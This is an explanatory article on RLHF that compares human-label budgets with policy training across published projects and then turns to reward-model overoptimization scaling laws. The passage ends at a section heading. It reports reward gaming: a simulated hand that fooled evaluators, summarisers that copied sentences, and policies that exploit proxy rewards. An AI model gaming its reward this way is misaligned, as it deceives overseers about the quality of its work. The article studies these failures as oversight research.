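# Ratios of oversight labels to policy updates in reward-model training

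## How human judgements train a model through a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model towards behaviour that people can recognise as good but cannot write down as a formula. People compare the model's outputs and record which they prefer. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences and expresses its prediction as a score. The first model is then trained to earn high scores, often over millions of outputs, and the reward model grades every one. A fairly small number of human judgements therefore guides a very large amount of training, and the ratio between the two affects both the cost of training and how far people can trust the result.

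*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used the method on Atari games and simulated robots. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied it to text, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to build InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that follows instructions. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) still sets out the same three stages: supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and reinforcement learning.

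### One comparison, from prompt to policy update

In the first stage, developers take a language model that has learned to continue text from the internet and fine-tune it on human-written examples of the task. The result is the initial policy. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that picks actions. The term fits a language model because, as *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes, the model builds a response by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Developers keep a frozen copy of the initial policy for later.

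Human judgements enter in the second stage. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one of these posts, a twenty-year-old is taking a girl he met at a festival to the beach and wants advice. One model's summary covers the girl, the beach and the request for advice. Another model's summary adds that this is his first ever date, that they are cycling there and that he is nervous. If a labeller reads the post and picks the fuller summary, the post, the two summaries and the choice make up one oversight label.

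Labellers choose between responses instead of scoring each one, because people score inconsistently. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that labellers struggled to make fine numerical distinctions, and that comparisons gave almost as much useful information as scores. They also had labellers pick the best of four responses, so that one reading of the prompt covered more options.

The reward model usually begins as a copy of the fine-tuned language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Write that number as $r(x,y)$ for prompt $x$ and response $y$. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two scores into a probability that the labeller prefers response $y_w$ to response $y_l$:

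$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

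averaged over all the labels. Say the reward model gives the fuller beach summary 1.2 and the plainer one 0.2. The difference of 1.0 implies a 73% chance that the labeller picks the fuller one. She did, so the loss is 0.31. Had she picked the other, it would have been 1.31, and the correction to the scores would have been nearly three times as strong. Since only differences enter the formula, the zero point is arbitrary. Stiennon and colleagues set it so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged zero.

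A choice between two responses conveys at most one bit of information, but the reward model trained on such choices assigns a score to any text. Its scores must therefore depend mostly on generalisation. Chaudhari and colleagues consider this the method's weak point because, with so little feedback, the model will give wrong scores to some kinds of text that its training data didn't cover.

In the third stage, the policy produces new responses and the reward model scores them. Each response, such as a new summary of the beach post, is a policy sample. Most of the work described here used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient algorithm. From a batch of scored samples, PPO raises the probability of token choices that led to better scores than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to worse ones, keeping each step small relative to the most recent version of the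 policy. Each such change to the parameters is a policy update. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation runs, PPO went over each batch of 512 samples four times, making four updates per batch.

The score that PPO maximises includes a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta\, g(x,y), \qquad g(x,y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the current policy, $\pi_0$ is the frozen copy from the first stage and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the frozen copy to write a given summary, the logarithm is about 3. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a raw score of 1.2 falls to 0.9. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own samples is the KL divergence, the usual measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, given in nats. A model that used to answer "yes" to a question half the time and now always does has moved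 0.69 nats on it.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing into a single style of answer, and it keeps the policy's output close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. The second reason matters more for label counts, since it implies that the labels are useful only for text similar to that training text.

A reward model can also improve outputs without any policy update. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt, such as 16 summaries of the beach post, and the reader sees only the one the reward model scores highest. This also shifts the distribution of outputs away from the policy's original distribution, by a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, or about 1.8 nats for $n = 16$. Researchers like the procedure because it is simple and they can compute the shift exactly.

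### Why the overseer cannot judge every sample

PPO does not mathematically require a reward model, since a person could score each sample instead. Christiano and colleagues called this "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and simple arithmetic supports them. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on two million samples, which would take a million comparisons to judge in pairs. The contractors who compared Christiano's one- to two-second video clips needed three to five seconds per answer, and at that speed a million comparisons would take about 1,100 hours. A well-funded team could manage that, but text takes longer to read. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of methods for assessing the quality of written work, the typical human evaluation took a few minutes. At five minutes each, the million comparisons for a single training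 run would take one person about 40 working years.

Delay is a separate obstacle that hiring more people does not remove. PPO needs the scores for one batch before it can update the policy and generate the next. Ziegler and colleagues collected some of their labels while the policy was training, and had to write a rule that paused the run whenever the labellers fell behind. Commercial labelling is slower still. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of his handbook on RLHF, Lambert describes vendors who deliver weekly under contracts of about six weeks, with mathematics and coding work booked weeks ahead. Two million samples in batches of 512 make about 3,900 batches, so a run that had to wait for a weekly delivery for each batch would last about 75 years.

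The reward model solves both problems because developers collect a set of human judgements once, then use the model trained on them to score every later sample. The idea is older than its use on language models. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) treats oversight as a budget and imagines a cleaning robot whose true objective is how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours. Nobody will do that after every training episode, so the robot might instead get a few thorough inspections and learn from them which easily observed signals, such as visible dirt on the floor, predict the user's verdict. Arbital's essay *Efficient feedback* proposes training an evaluator to predict human ratings and running it alongside the system that it evaluates. But the essay also notes that as a system learns, it starts to give different answers, which need new feedback.

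Two further terms, proxy reward and gold reward, describe what happens when the feedback runs out. The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the gold reward is the score by the standard that developers care about. For the beach summary, the proxy reward might be 1.2 and a careful reader's score 0.9 on the same scale. A gap of that size does little harm if the two rewards rise together. In overoptimization, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, illustrate this with length. If longer answers were better throughout the labelled data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers well past the length readers want.

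### When one judgement takes an hour

When labels are cheap, developers can buy more of them, but this becomes less feasible as the work under review gets harder to assess. For *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, experts in the relevant occupation ranked finished pieces of work, and a single comparison took over an hour on average. A thousand hours of labour yields fewer than a thousand of these comparisons, compared with roughly 900,000 comparisons of short video clips. The people able to make these expert comparisons are also scarce.

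Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems when human attention or ability falls short. It covers two difficulties: outputs that no person can tell are right or wrong, and outputs that an expert could judge individually but that the model produces in far too great a number. Ye and Benton (2026) address the second in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They get more information from each judgement by having the expert write a full critique, and they ask for new critiques once the proxy is no longer a good guide.

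Proposals to help people judge questions they could not answer alone tend to increase the human time each label takes. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggest that two AI agents debate a question in short alternating statements, and that a human then judges which agent gave the most true and useful information. They hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie, so that the judge can settle questions she could not have answered alone. But she now has to follow a whole debate to produce one label. Irving and colleagues expected human time to run short, so they proposed that a reward model judge most of the debates. They argue that this model could be weaker than the debaters and learn from less data, because judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. The proposal relies heavily on that assumption, but researchers can at least test the reward model by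 showing the same debate to it and to a person.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, no frontier laboratory has been documented using protocols of this sort in production. Claims about amortizing very expensive judgements therefore rest on experiments and on extrapolation from cheaper settings.

### A large model in place of the labellers

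Most of those experiments use no human labellers. Finding where the gold reward peaks requires measuring it repeatedly during training, for many reward models and label-set sizes, and the differences are often small. Gao and colleagues judged that human labels would cost too much for this, so they built a synthetic setting in which the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work replaced the human labellers. A policy wrote pairs of responses, this gold model scored both, and the response with the higher score was always labelled as preferred. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised policies against them with PPO or best-of-n sampling. The gold model also scored the policies' outputs, without influencing the optimisation, so the researchers could plot both rewards against KL divergence.

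Researchers have used software in place of human labellers for some time. Christiano and colleagues ran some experiments with a synthetic overseer that answered according to the game's true score, and others with real people. Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier of product reviews as a mock labeller. In Ye and Benton's experiments, Claude Opus models act as the expert while a smaller model learns to write short stories or research plans.

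The design measures how faithfully a reward model reproduces its labeller's judgements. It cannot measure how well those judgements reflect what people want, which Gao and colleagues call their main limitation. In one of the early robotics experiments, a simulated hand fooled human evaluators by learning to look, from the camera's angle, as though it had grasped a ball. Ziegler and colleagues' summarisers learned to copy whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy. An experiment that treats the gold model's scores as the truth cannot detect either failure.

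Human labels are also noisier. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, whereas Gao's gold model always labels the same comparison the same way. The gold and proxy models in that study also share an architecture and much of their training, so they may make the same mistakes. Gao and colleagues list this correlation among the reasons their results might not transfer. All these differences probably make a given number of labels look more useful than it would be with people, so it seems safest to assume that synthetic results underestimate how many human labels are needed but are more reliable about the shape of the curves.

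Anyone planning a training run has to decide how many labels to collect, when to collect them, and how much to train the policy. These choices depend on one another, so the number of labels needed varies with their timing and the amount of policy training. Developers can collect all the labels before policy training starts (offline labelling), in separate rounds with a retrained reward model each time (batched), or continuously while the policy trains (online). They can measure policy training in samples, updates or nats of KL divergence.

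## Reported label budgets and how the ratio is counted

To compare the human effort in a training run with the amount of training it guides, one needs three numbers: the oversight labels, the policy samples and the policy updates. Samples per label, also called the amortization ratio, is the number of policy samples that the reward model scores divided by the number of labels it learned from. Labels per update is the number of labels divided by the number of policy updates in the same run. With $L$ labels, $S$ samples and $N$ updates:

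$$\text{samples per label}=\frac{S}{L},\qquad \text{labels per update}=\frac{L}{N}$$

If PPO passes $E$ times over each batch of $B$ samples and splits each pass into $M$ minibatches, with one update for each, the number of updates is

$$N=\frac{S}{B}\times E\times M$$

Suppose a team collects 10,000 comparisons and trains on 100,000 samples in batches of 500, with four passes over each batch and one update per pass. That makes 200 batches and 800 updates, so there are 10 samples per label and 12.5 labels per update. If the team halves the batch size, the number of updates doubles and labels per update falls to 6.25, although the labels and samples are the same. Because labels per update depends partly on optimiser settings, samples per label is the better guide to how heavily training relies on each judgement.

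The usual argument for using a reward model assumes that samples far outnumber labels. That holds for the early experiments, but the gap is much smaller in later projects. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a final stage of reinforcement learning that used fewer samples than the number of comparisons Meta had collected. The apparent gap also depends heavily on what one counts as a label and as a sample.

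### Atari games and simulated robots

In the Atari experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors labeled 5,500 comparisons for each of seven games, and the agent played each game for 50 million timesteps. Sixteen copies of the agent played in parallel, and the policy was updated every time each copy had taken five steps, so one update used 80 timesteps. Training on each game therefore took 625,000 updates, or about 114 per label.

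Samples per label is harder to define, because a game has no obvious equivalent of a written response. The reward model scored every timestep, which gives about 9,100 timesteps per label. The contractors compared pairs of 25-timestep clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, rather than single timesteps. Dividing the agent's play into clips of that length gives two million clips, or 364 per label. A third measure is the share of play that the contractors watched. At 15 timesteps per second, the agent played for about 930 hours, and the contractors saw about five of them, or roughly half a percent. This is consistent with the paper's statement that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.

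For comparison with language models, the figure of 364 seems the fairest, since a clip, like a response, is the thing the overseer judges.

Neither ratio measures how often the reward model trained on each label. It trained continuously on a buffer of the latest 3,000 labels, processing about one label for every ten timesteps of play. Over a full run, it processed labels about five million times, or about 900 times for each label collected. Reward models for language usually train on each label once. Ouyang and colleagues found that theirs quickly overfit when trained for several passes over the data. In both settings, samples per label measures only how often the finished scores are used.

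On the simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic comparisons, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which one of the researchers made in less than an hour.

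Results on Atari were more mixed. The agents improved substantially on most games, but on several they performed worse than agents trained on the game's own score. The 5,500 human comparisons often performed about as well as roughly 3,300 synthetic ones, or 40% fewer. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to watch.

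Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labels at the US minimum wage. They concluded that further savings on labels already had diminishing returns, so there was little reason to push the ratio higher. A high ratio in these experiments therefore reflects the low cost of running the game as much as the limited supply of human time.

Training runs with similar ratios can produce different results depending on when the labels are collected. In one comparison, the researchers collected about the same number of labels, but all at the start of training instead of throughout, and the reward model captured only part of the true reward. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys.

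### Fifteen summaries per comparison

The units are simpler in the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues, because the labellers and the reward model both judged whole summaries. The published set has 64,832 comparisons and each policy trained on a million samples, or about 15 samples per label. Reinforcement learning used about 288,000 posts, minus a small validation set, so each policy wrote three or four summaries per post on average.

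The same project shows that labels per update can be an uninformative ratio, because it changes with batch size even when the numbers of labels and samples stay the same. The 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained in batches of 512 and the 6.7-billion-parameter policy in batches of 256, both with four passes over each batch. If each pass made one update, the smaller policy made about 7,800 updates and the larger about 15,600, which gives 8.3 and 4.1 labels per update.

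At this ratio the labels had a large effect. Readers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries.

Published label counts differ even for this well-documented project. Touvron and colleagues, who reused the data, list 176,625 comparisons. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), which examines how to reproduce the summarisation results, counts comparisons by the models that wrote the summaries, for a total of more than 92,000. Part of the difference probably comes from comparisons collected to evaluate models, which the researchers released alongside the training data. Dividing a million samples by each total gives about 15, 11 or 6 samples per label.

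Of the 64,832 comparisons, the largest group, 18,065, sets a human-written summary against one from a model trained by imitation. Another 16,273 compare two summaries from that same model. Only about 19,000 include a summary from a policy that had been through reinforcement learning, which is the kind of output the reward model has to score during training. If only those counted as labels, the ratio would be above 50. That is too strict, since a reward model can learn a good deal about summaries from other models' attempts, but counting all 64,832 is probably too generous.

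Repeated judgements raise the label count without giving the reward model new text. By the definition used here, three labellers judging the same pair produce three labels. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one judgement per comparison to cover more comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their questions to five labellers each and included the repeats in their totals. At that rate, 60,000 labels cover about 50,000 different questions.

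### InstructGPT: rankings or pairs?

The choice of unit matters most for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues asked labellers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. The reward model trained on rankings for 33,207 prompts, of which customers wrote 26,584 and labellers wrote 6,623. Each policy then trained on about 256,000 samples.

If one ranking is one label, the ratio is

$$\frac{256{,}000}{33{,}207}\approx 7.7$$

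The reward model learned from the pairs of responses within each ranking, rather than from the ranking directly. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 for four responses and 36 for nine. If every prompt had four responses, there would be about 199,000 pairs and 1.3 samples per pair; if every prompt had nine, there would be about 1.2 million pairs and 0.2 samples per pair. According to the paper, there were an order of magnitude more pairs than prompts, which suggests roughly 0.8 samples per pair. InstructGPT therefore had about eight times as many samples as labels if each ranking counts as one label, but probably slightly fewer samples than labels if each pair does.

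There are good reasons not to treat the pairs as separate labels. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, then A's place above C follows without further judgement. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single training pass made the reward model overfit, because each response appeared in several closely related comparisons. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

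Counting bits of information is a compromise between counting rankings and counting pairs. Four responses can be put in 24 different orders, so ranking them conveys at most $\log_2 24$, or 4.6 bits, compared with 6 bits if the six pairwise choices were independent. Nine responses allow 362,880 orders, or 18.5 bits, compared with 36. On that basis the ratio lies between 0.4 and 1.7 samples per bit. These bit counts are upper limits, since labellers disagree and make mistakes, but they are a more realistic measure of what the reward model could learn than the number of pairs. The ranking is the better unit for budgeting human time, although nine responses take longer to read than four.

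The number of labels per update varies just as widely. Each batch of 512 samples was split into eight minibatches of 64, and the policy trained on each batch once. About 500 batches therefore gave about 4,000 updates, or 8.3 rankings per update, which is equivalent to between 50 and 300 pairs. The smaller summarisation policy also had 8.3 labels per update, but ranking up to nine responses is much more work than choosing between two summaries.

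Ouyang and colleagues trained a single reward model on the labels and used it to train policies of three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. Three runs of 256,000 samples total 768,000, or 23 per ranking. Variants and discarded experiments would raise that number. The ratio for one run is the right measure of how heavily that run relied on the reward model, but it understates how much training a developer gets from the labels over a whole project.

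Another 17,887 rankings went into a validation set used to check the reward model rather than train it. Because these also took human time, they can be counted too, which lowers the ratio for one run from 7.7 to 5.0.

Projects also differ in which judgements they keep. The InstructGPT interface encouraged labellers to mark similar responses as tied, and the researchers later dropped these ties, so the pair counts above are slightly too high. Christiano and colleagues kept ties, counting each as half a preference for each clip, and discarded only the comparisons that a contractor could not judge. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) left out every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed the weakest available preference. Its comparisons also came in groups of about four from the same conversation,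 so there were fewer independent judgements than comparisons.

### Llama 2: more comparisons than samples

Meta collected 1,418,091 comparison labels for Llama 2-Chat over 14 weekly batches, many more than any of these projects did. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt and chose between two responses, usually as part of a longer conversation. Touvron and colleagues preferred this to ranking several responses because it gave them a wider variety of prompts.

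The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last, as Meta added annotators and they became faster. The first seven batches together contain a fifth of the comparisons, and the last three contain 45%. Most of the labels therefore compare outputs from later and better versions of the model.

These later comparisons were harder to judge. Annotators had to pick a winner and record whether it was significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (an option that also covered being unsure). Touvron and colleagues show in a chart, without giving percentages, that the share in the last category rose dramatically over the batches while the share of clear preferences fell. This happened because, as the model improved, annotators more often faced two responses of equally high quality.

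The reward models were also less accurate on close comparisons. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the model trained for helpfulness matched the annotator's choice 80.7% of the time when one response was rated "significantly better". This fell to 67.5% for "better", 60.9% for "slightly better" and 54.7% for near-ties, where guessing would give 50%. The largest batches therefore had the highest share of labels that the reward model could barely predict. InstructGPT's researchers would have dropped many of these comparisons as ties.

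The late labels still have some value because they concern the kind of text the reward model will have to score next, and the reward models' accuracy was still rising with more data when collection ended. But 1.4 million comparisons of this sort probably contain much less information than 1.4 million clear preferences would.

The reinforcement learning was short by comparison. PPO ran for 200 to 400 iterations with a batch of 512 samples each, which makes between 102,400 and 204,800 samples. Dividing by Meta's own comparisons gives

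$$\frac{102{,}400}{1{,}418{,}091}\approx 0.07 \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{204{,}800}{1{,}418{,}091}\approx 0.14$$

so there were between 7 and 14 comparisons for every PPO sample. Each batch split into eight minibatches with one update for each, making 1,600 to 3,200 updates in all and between 440 and 890 labels per update.

This result does not depend on the exact count. Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety on different mixtures of the data, so neither learned equally from every comparison. But even half the comparisons would outnumber the samples by more than three to one. The PPO runs for all four model sizes, from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, used at most about 820,000 samples in total, still well below the 1.4 million comparisons.

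Meta also had about 1.5 million comparisons from public collections, over a million of them from the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Including these raises the total to 2.9 million and lowers the ratio to between 0.04 and 0.07. However, few of the public comparisons involve Llama 2's own outputs. Touvron and colleagues say they aimed to learn preferences about their own model's responses, and kept the public data because it did no harm and might help the reward model generalise. Meta's own total is therefore the better denominator for measuring how closely people oversaw this model.

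#### The samples that rejection sampling adds

PPO was only the last step, however. For most of the project, Meta used rejection sampling, which is best-of-n sampling followed by training on the winning responses. The 70-billion-parameter model generated the candidates. Every response counts as a policy sample by the definition used here, because the reward model scored it during training, although only the winners led directly to an update.

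The description of rejection sampling doesn't give the number of responses per prompt or the number of prompts in the actual runs, and these could easily change the overall ratio. Matching Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would take about 1.2 million rejection samples on top of the longest PPO run. That means about 120,000 prompts at 10 responses per prompt, or 12,000 at 100. Either seems quite possible for a project of this size, spread over several versions of the model. The low ratio applies to the PPO stage, but across all of Llama 2's training there may well have been more samples than labels.

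Even in that stage, people would have been too slow to replace the reward model. An iteration with the largest model took about 330 seconds, so annotators would have had to compare 256 pairs of responses every five and a half minutes for 18 to 37 hours.

### The budgets side by side

The table gives each project's totals in the unit its labellers worked in, except where noted. A dash means the ratio cannot be determined from the figures. In the Atari row, each sample is a clip of 25 timesteps. The update counts in the 2020 rows are calculated assuming one update per pass over a batch.

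| Year | Run | Oversight labels | Policy samples | Samples per label | Labels per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues, Atari | 5,500 clip comparisons | 2,000,000 clips | 364 | 0.009 |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots | 700 clip comparisons | — | — | — |
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, writing style | 5,000 choices from four | 2,000,000 | 400 | 0.6 |
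| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | 60,000 choices from four | 2,000,000 | 33 | 3.8 |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues, smaller policy | 64,832 comparisons | 1,000,000 | 15 | 8.3 |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues, larger policy | 64,832 comparisons | 1,000,000 | 15 | 4.1 |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues, by ranking | 33,207 rankings | 256,000 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues, by pair | 199,000 to 1,195,000 pairs | 256,000 | 0.2 to 1.3 | 50 to 300 |
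| 2022 | Bai and colleagues, robustness runs | about 70,000 comparisons | over 150,000 | over 2 | — |
| 2023 | Touvron and colleagues, PPO stage, Meta's labels | 1,418,091 comparisons | 102,400 to 204,800 | 0.07 to 0.14 | 440 to 890 |
| 2023 | Touvron and colleagues, PPO stage, with public data | 2,919,326 comparisons | 102,400 to 204,800 | 0.04 to 0.07 | 910 to 1,820 |

The claim that samples far outnumber labels is correct for the experiments of 2017 to 2019 and still reasonable for the 2020 summarization experiments. Whether it holds for InstructGPT depends on the unit counted, and it is false for the PPO stage of Llama 2.

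The tasks in the table changed along with the dates, and the highest and lowest ratios come from tasks of very different breadth, so the table is not good evidence of a steady trend. Ziegler and colleagues trained a model toward a simple goal, making text sound more positive, and found that 20,000 labels worked no better than 5,000. A general assistant has to handle code, advice, jokes and dangerous requests, and its reward model needs examples of all of them.

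The fall in the ratio also looks different if one counts the policy's decisions instead of its finished responses. A language model makes one decision per token, and a game-playing agent makes one per timestep. The Atari agents made 50 million decisions. The summarisation policies wrote a million summaries of at most 48 tokens, so they made up to 48 million decisions. If Llama 2's PPO samples were about as long as the responses in Meta's comparison data, which averaged 234 tokens, its PPO stage involved 24 to 48 million decisions. By this measure, the amount of reinforcement learning changed little in six years, while the number of labels grew more than 250-fold.

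The comparison is limited because the Atari reward model scored every timestep, whereas a reward model for language normally gives one score to a whole response, which offers less guidance on each decision. It still suggests that the lower ratios come mostly from developers buying more labels for broader tasks and from policies writing longer responses. The lower ratios are therefore weak evidence that developers had come to trust their reward models less.

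### What the published figures leave out

More recent academic work uses a similar number of samples. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) trained summarisation policies with PPO on 300,000 samples and with its own method on 200,000 to 300,000. If its reward models were trained on the public Reddit comparisons, a run of 300,000 samples used three to five samples per label, depending on whether the comparisons are counted as 64,832 or 92,000.

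The ratio is no longer well defined when machines supply some of the labels. One method tested in that work samples new outputs from the policy, has a machine label them and retrains the reward model on the result. These labels enlarge the reward model's training set without any new human judgement. Counting them as oversight labels would make the ratio fall just when people's share in the process is shrinking, so it is clearer to report them separately. The public data available for Llama 2 included a small example of the same problem, a synthetic collection of 33,139 comparisons.

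Direct preference optimization (DPO), another of the methods, trains the policy directly on the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. Because no reward model scores new samples, samples per label is not a useful measure for DPO. The closest equivalent is the number of times the policy trains on each pair. In the 2025 experiments, DPO training on the summarisation task stopped after 100,000 samples because longer training made the results worse.

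Papers on methods that do use a reward model often omit basic numbers. Ouyang and colleagues come closest to a complete account, but they give only a range for the number of responses per prompt, which leaves a sixfold uncertainty in the number of pairs. The text of Christiano and colleagues' paper gives the number of labels for the robot tasks but not the length of the runs. Touvron and colleagues publish the size of every weekly batch but omit the rejection-sampling totals needed to tell whether samples or labels were more numerous overall.

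A developer could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing a short table, without releasing the labels themselves. For each round, the table would list the number of judgements, their format, how many were repeats or near-ties, and which version of the policy generated the outputs. It would also give the number of updates and the number of samples the reward model scored, including those discarded during training. Without such a table, outsiders can usually work out the ratio only to within a factor of several. The table above ends in 2023, so it is a guide to how the ratio behaves, not to the label budgets of 2026 models.

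## How much optimization a set of labels supports

Samples per label measures how heavily a training run used its reward model, but not whether that was too much. Suppose a team collects labels, trains a reward model once, and then keeps training a policy against it. The policy's outputs improve at first, then get worse as it overoptimizes. The team would want to know when the decline starts, and how much later it would start with more labels.

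Gao and colleagues were the first to measure in detail how much optimization a set of labels supports. They used a gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses and held back a tenth to test the proxies. In most of the reinforcement learning runs, they set the KL penalty to zero so the policy could drift well past the point where a developer would want to stop.

### A curve that rises and then falls

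They plot the gold reward against $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so $d$ grows in proportion to the change. Bai and colleagues, who trained on human labels, had already found that the proxy reward rises almost linearly with $d$.

The gold reward bends away from that line. If $R$ is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, these formulas fit the measurements:

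$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the method and the reward model. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold reward rises and $\beta$ how fast the reward model's errors reduce the gain. Gao and colleagues link each constant to a kind of error. A reward model overrates some responses by chance, and a policy that selects for high scores partly selects for these errors, which makes $\alpha$ smaller than the slope of the proxy reward. Other errors appear only when the policy writes text unlike the labelled data, such as very long answers, and these probably account for most of $\beta$.

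The turning point is where the slope of the curve reaches zero. For best-of-n the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, so the peak lies at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and its height is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. For reinforcement learning,

$$R'(d)=\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta=0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta d^*$$

With the made-up values $\alpha=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$, the peak is at $d^*=e^2\approx 7.4$, or 55 nats, and the gain there is 0.74. If a better reward model lowered $\beta$ to 0.09, the peak would move to 106 nats and the gain would rise to 0.93. Because a 10% change in $\beta$ nearly doubles the number of nats at the peak, a small error in estimating $\beta$ would make the predicted stopping point badly wrong. But the curve is flat near its top, so a team that overshoots $d^*$ by half still keeps 89% of the peak gain.

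The best-of-n formula has some predictive support. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to $n=1{,}000$, or about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold reward up to $n=60{,}000$, or about 10 nats. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure because its slope is infinite at $d=0$, so it cannot hold for very small changes.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the same formula fits DPO and two related methods, which have no separate reward model. They used GPT-4's judgments of summaries in place of the gold reward. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$, the shape Gao and colleagues use for best-of-n, did about as well. The evidence is therefore better for the rise and fall than for the logarithm in the formula.

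In their runs with loose limits on KL divergence, the policies performed best after training on about a quarter of the labelled pairs, and then deteriorated. A policy can therefore be optimized too far before it has used every label once.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that $\log n-(n-1)/n$, which researchers have usually treated as the exact KL divergence for best-of-n, is only an upper bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) extends the bound to a wider class of generative models. If a model has just two possible answers and gives each half the time, the true divergence can never exceed $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.8 nats for $n=16$ and keeps growing with $n$. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same response twice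 in $n$ attempts. That is usually true of paragraphs, so the error should matter little for the experiments described here, but it could matter a great deal for one-word answers.

### Below 2,000 comparisons

Gao and colleagues tested how the number of labels affects these curves by training 12-million-parameter reward models on datasets of different sizes. More labels gave a higher gold reward and less overoptimization. But $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed less smoothly with the number of labels than with the size of the reward model, so the researchers offered no formula for calculating a stopping point from the number of labels.

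Reward models of every size were barely better than guessing when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A model that gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693. The loss on held-out pairs was 0.686 with 2,000 comparisons and 0.655 with 8,000.

Training the reward model for more steps did not make up for a small dataset. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons take as many steps as one pass over 8,000, but the extra passes hardly changed the loss, which was 0.684, and did not change the gold reward after optimization. Using four times as many labels, by contrast, helped substantially.

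The figure of 2,000 is probably specific to this setup. Christiano's backflipping robot needed only 900 labels, although its task was far narrower than answering any instruction a user might type. Gao and colleagues were surprised that larger reward models needed just as many labels to start learning. They mention that other internal OpenAI results contradicted this, so the threshold may be an artefact.

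Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons would withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through more labels or a larger model. They found only weak evidence for this. If they are right, a team could partly make up for scarce labels with a larger reward model, and could judge the trade-off by held-out loss, which is easy to measure.

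### A ceiling that grows with the logarithm of the label count

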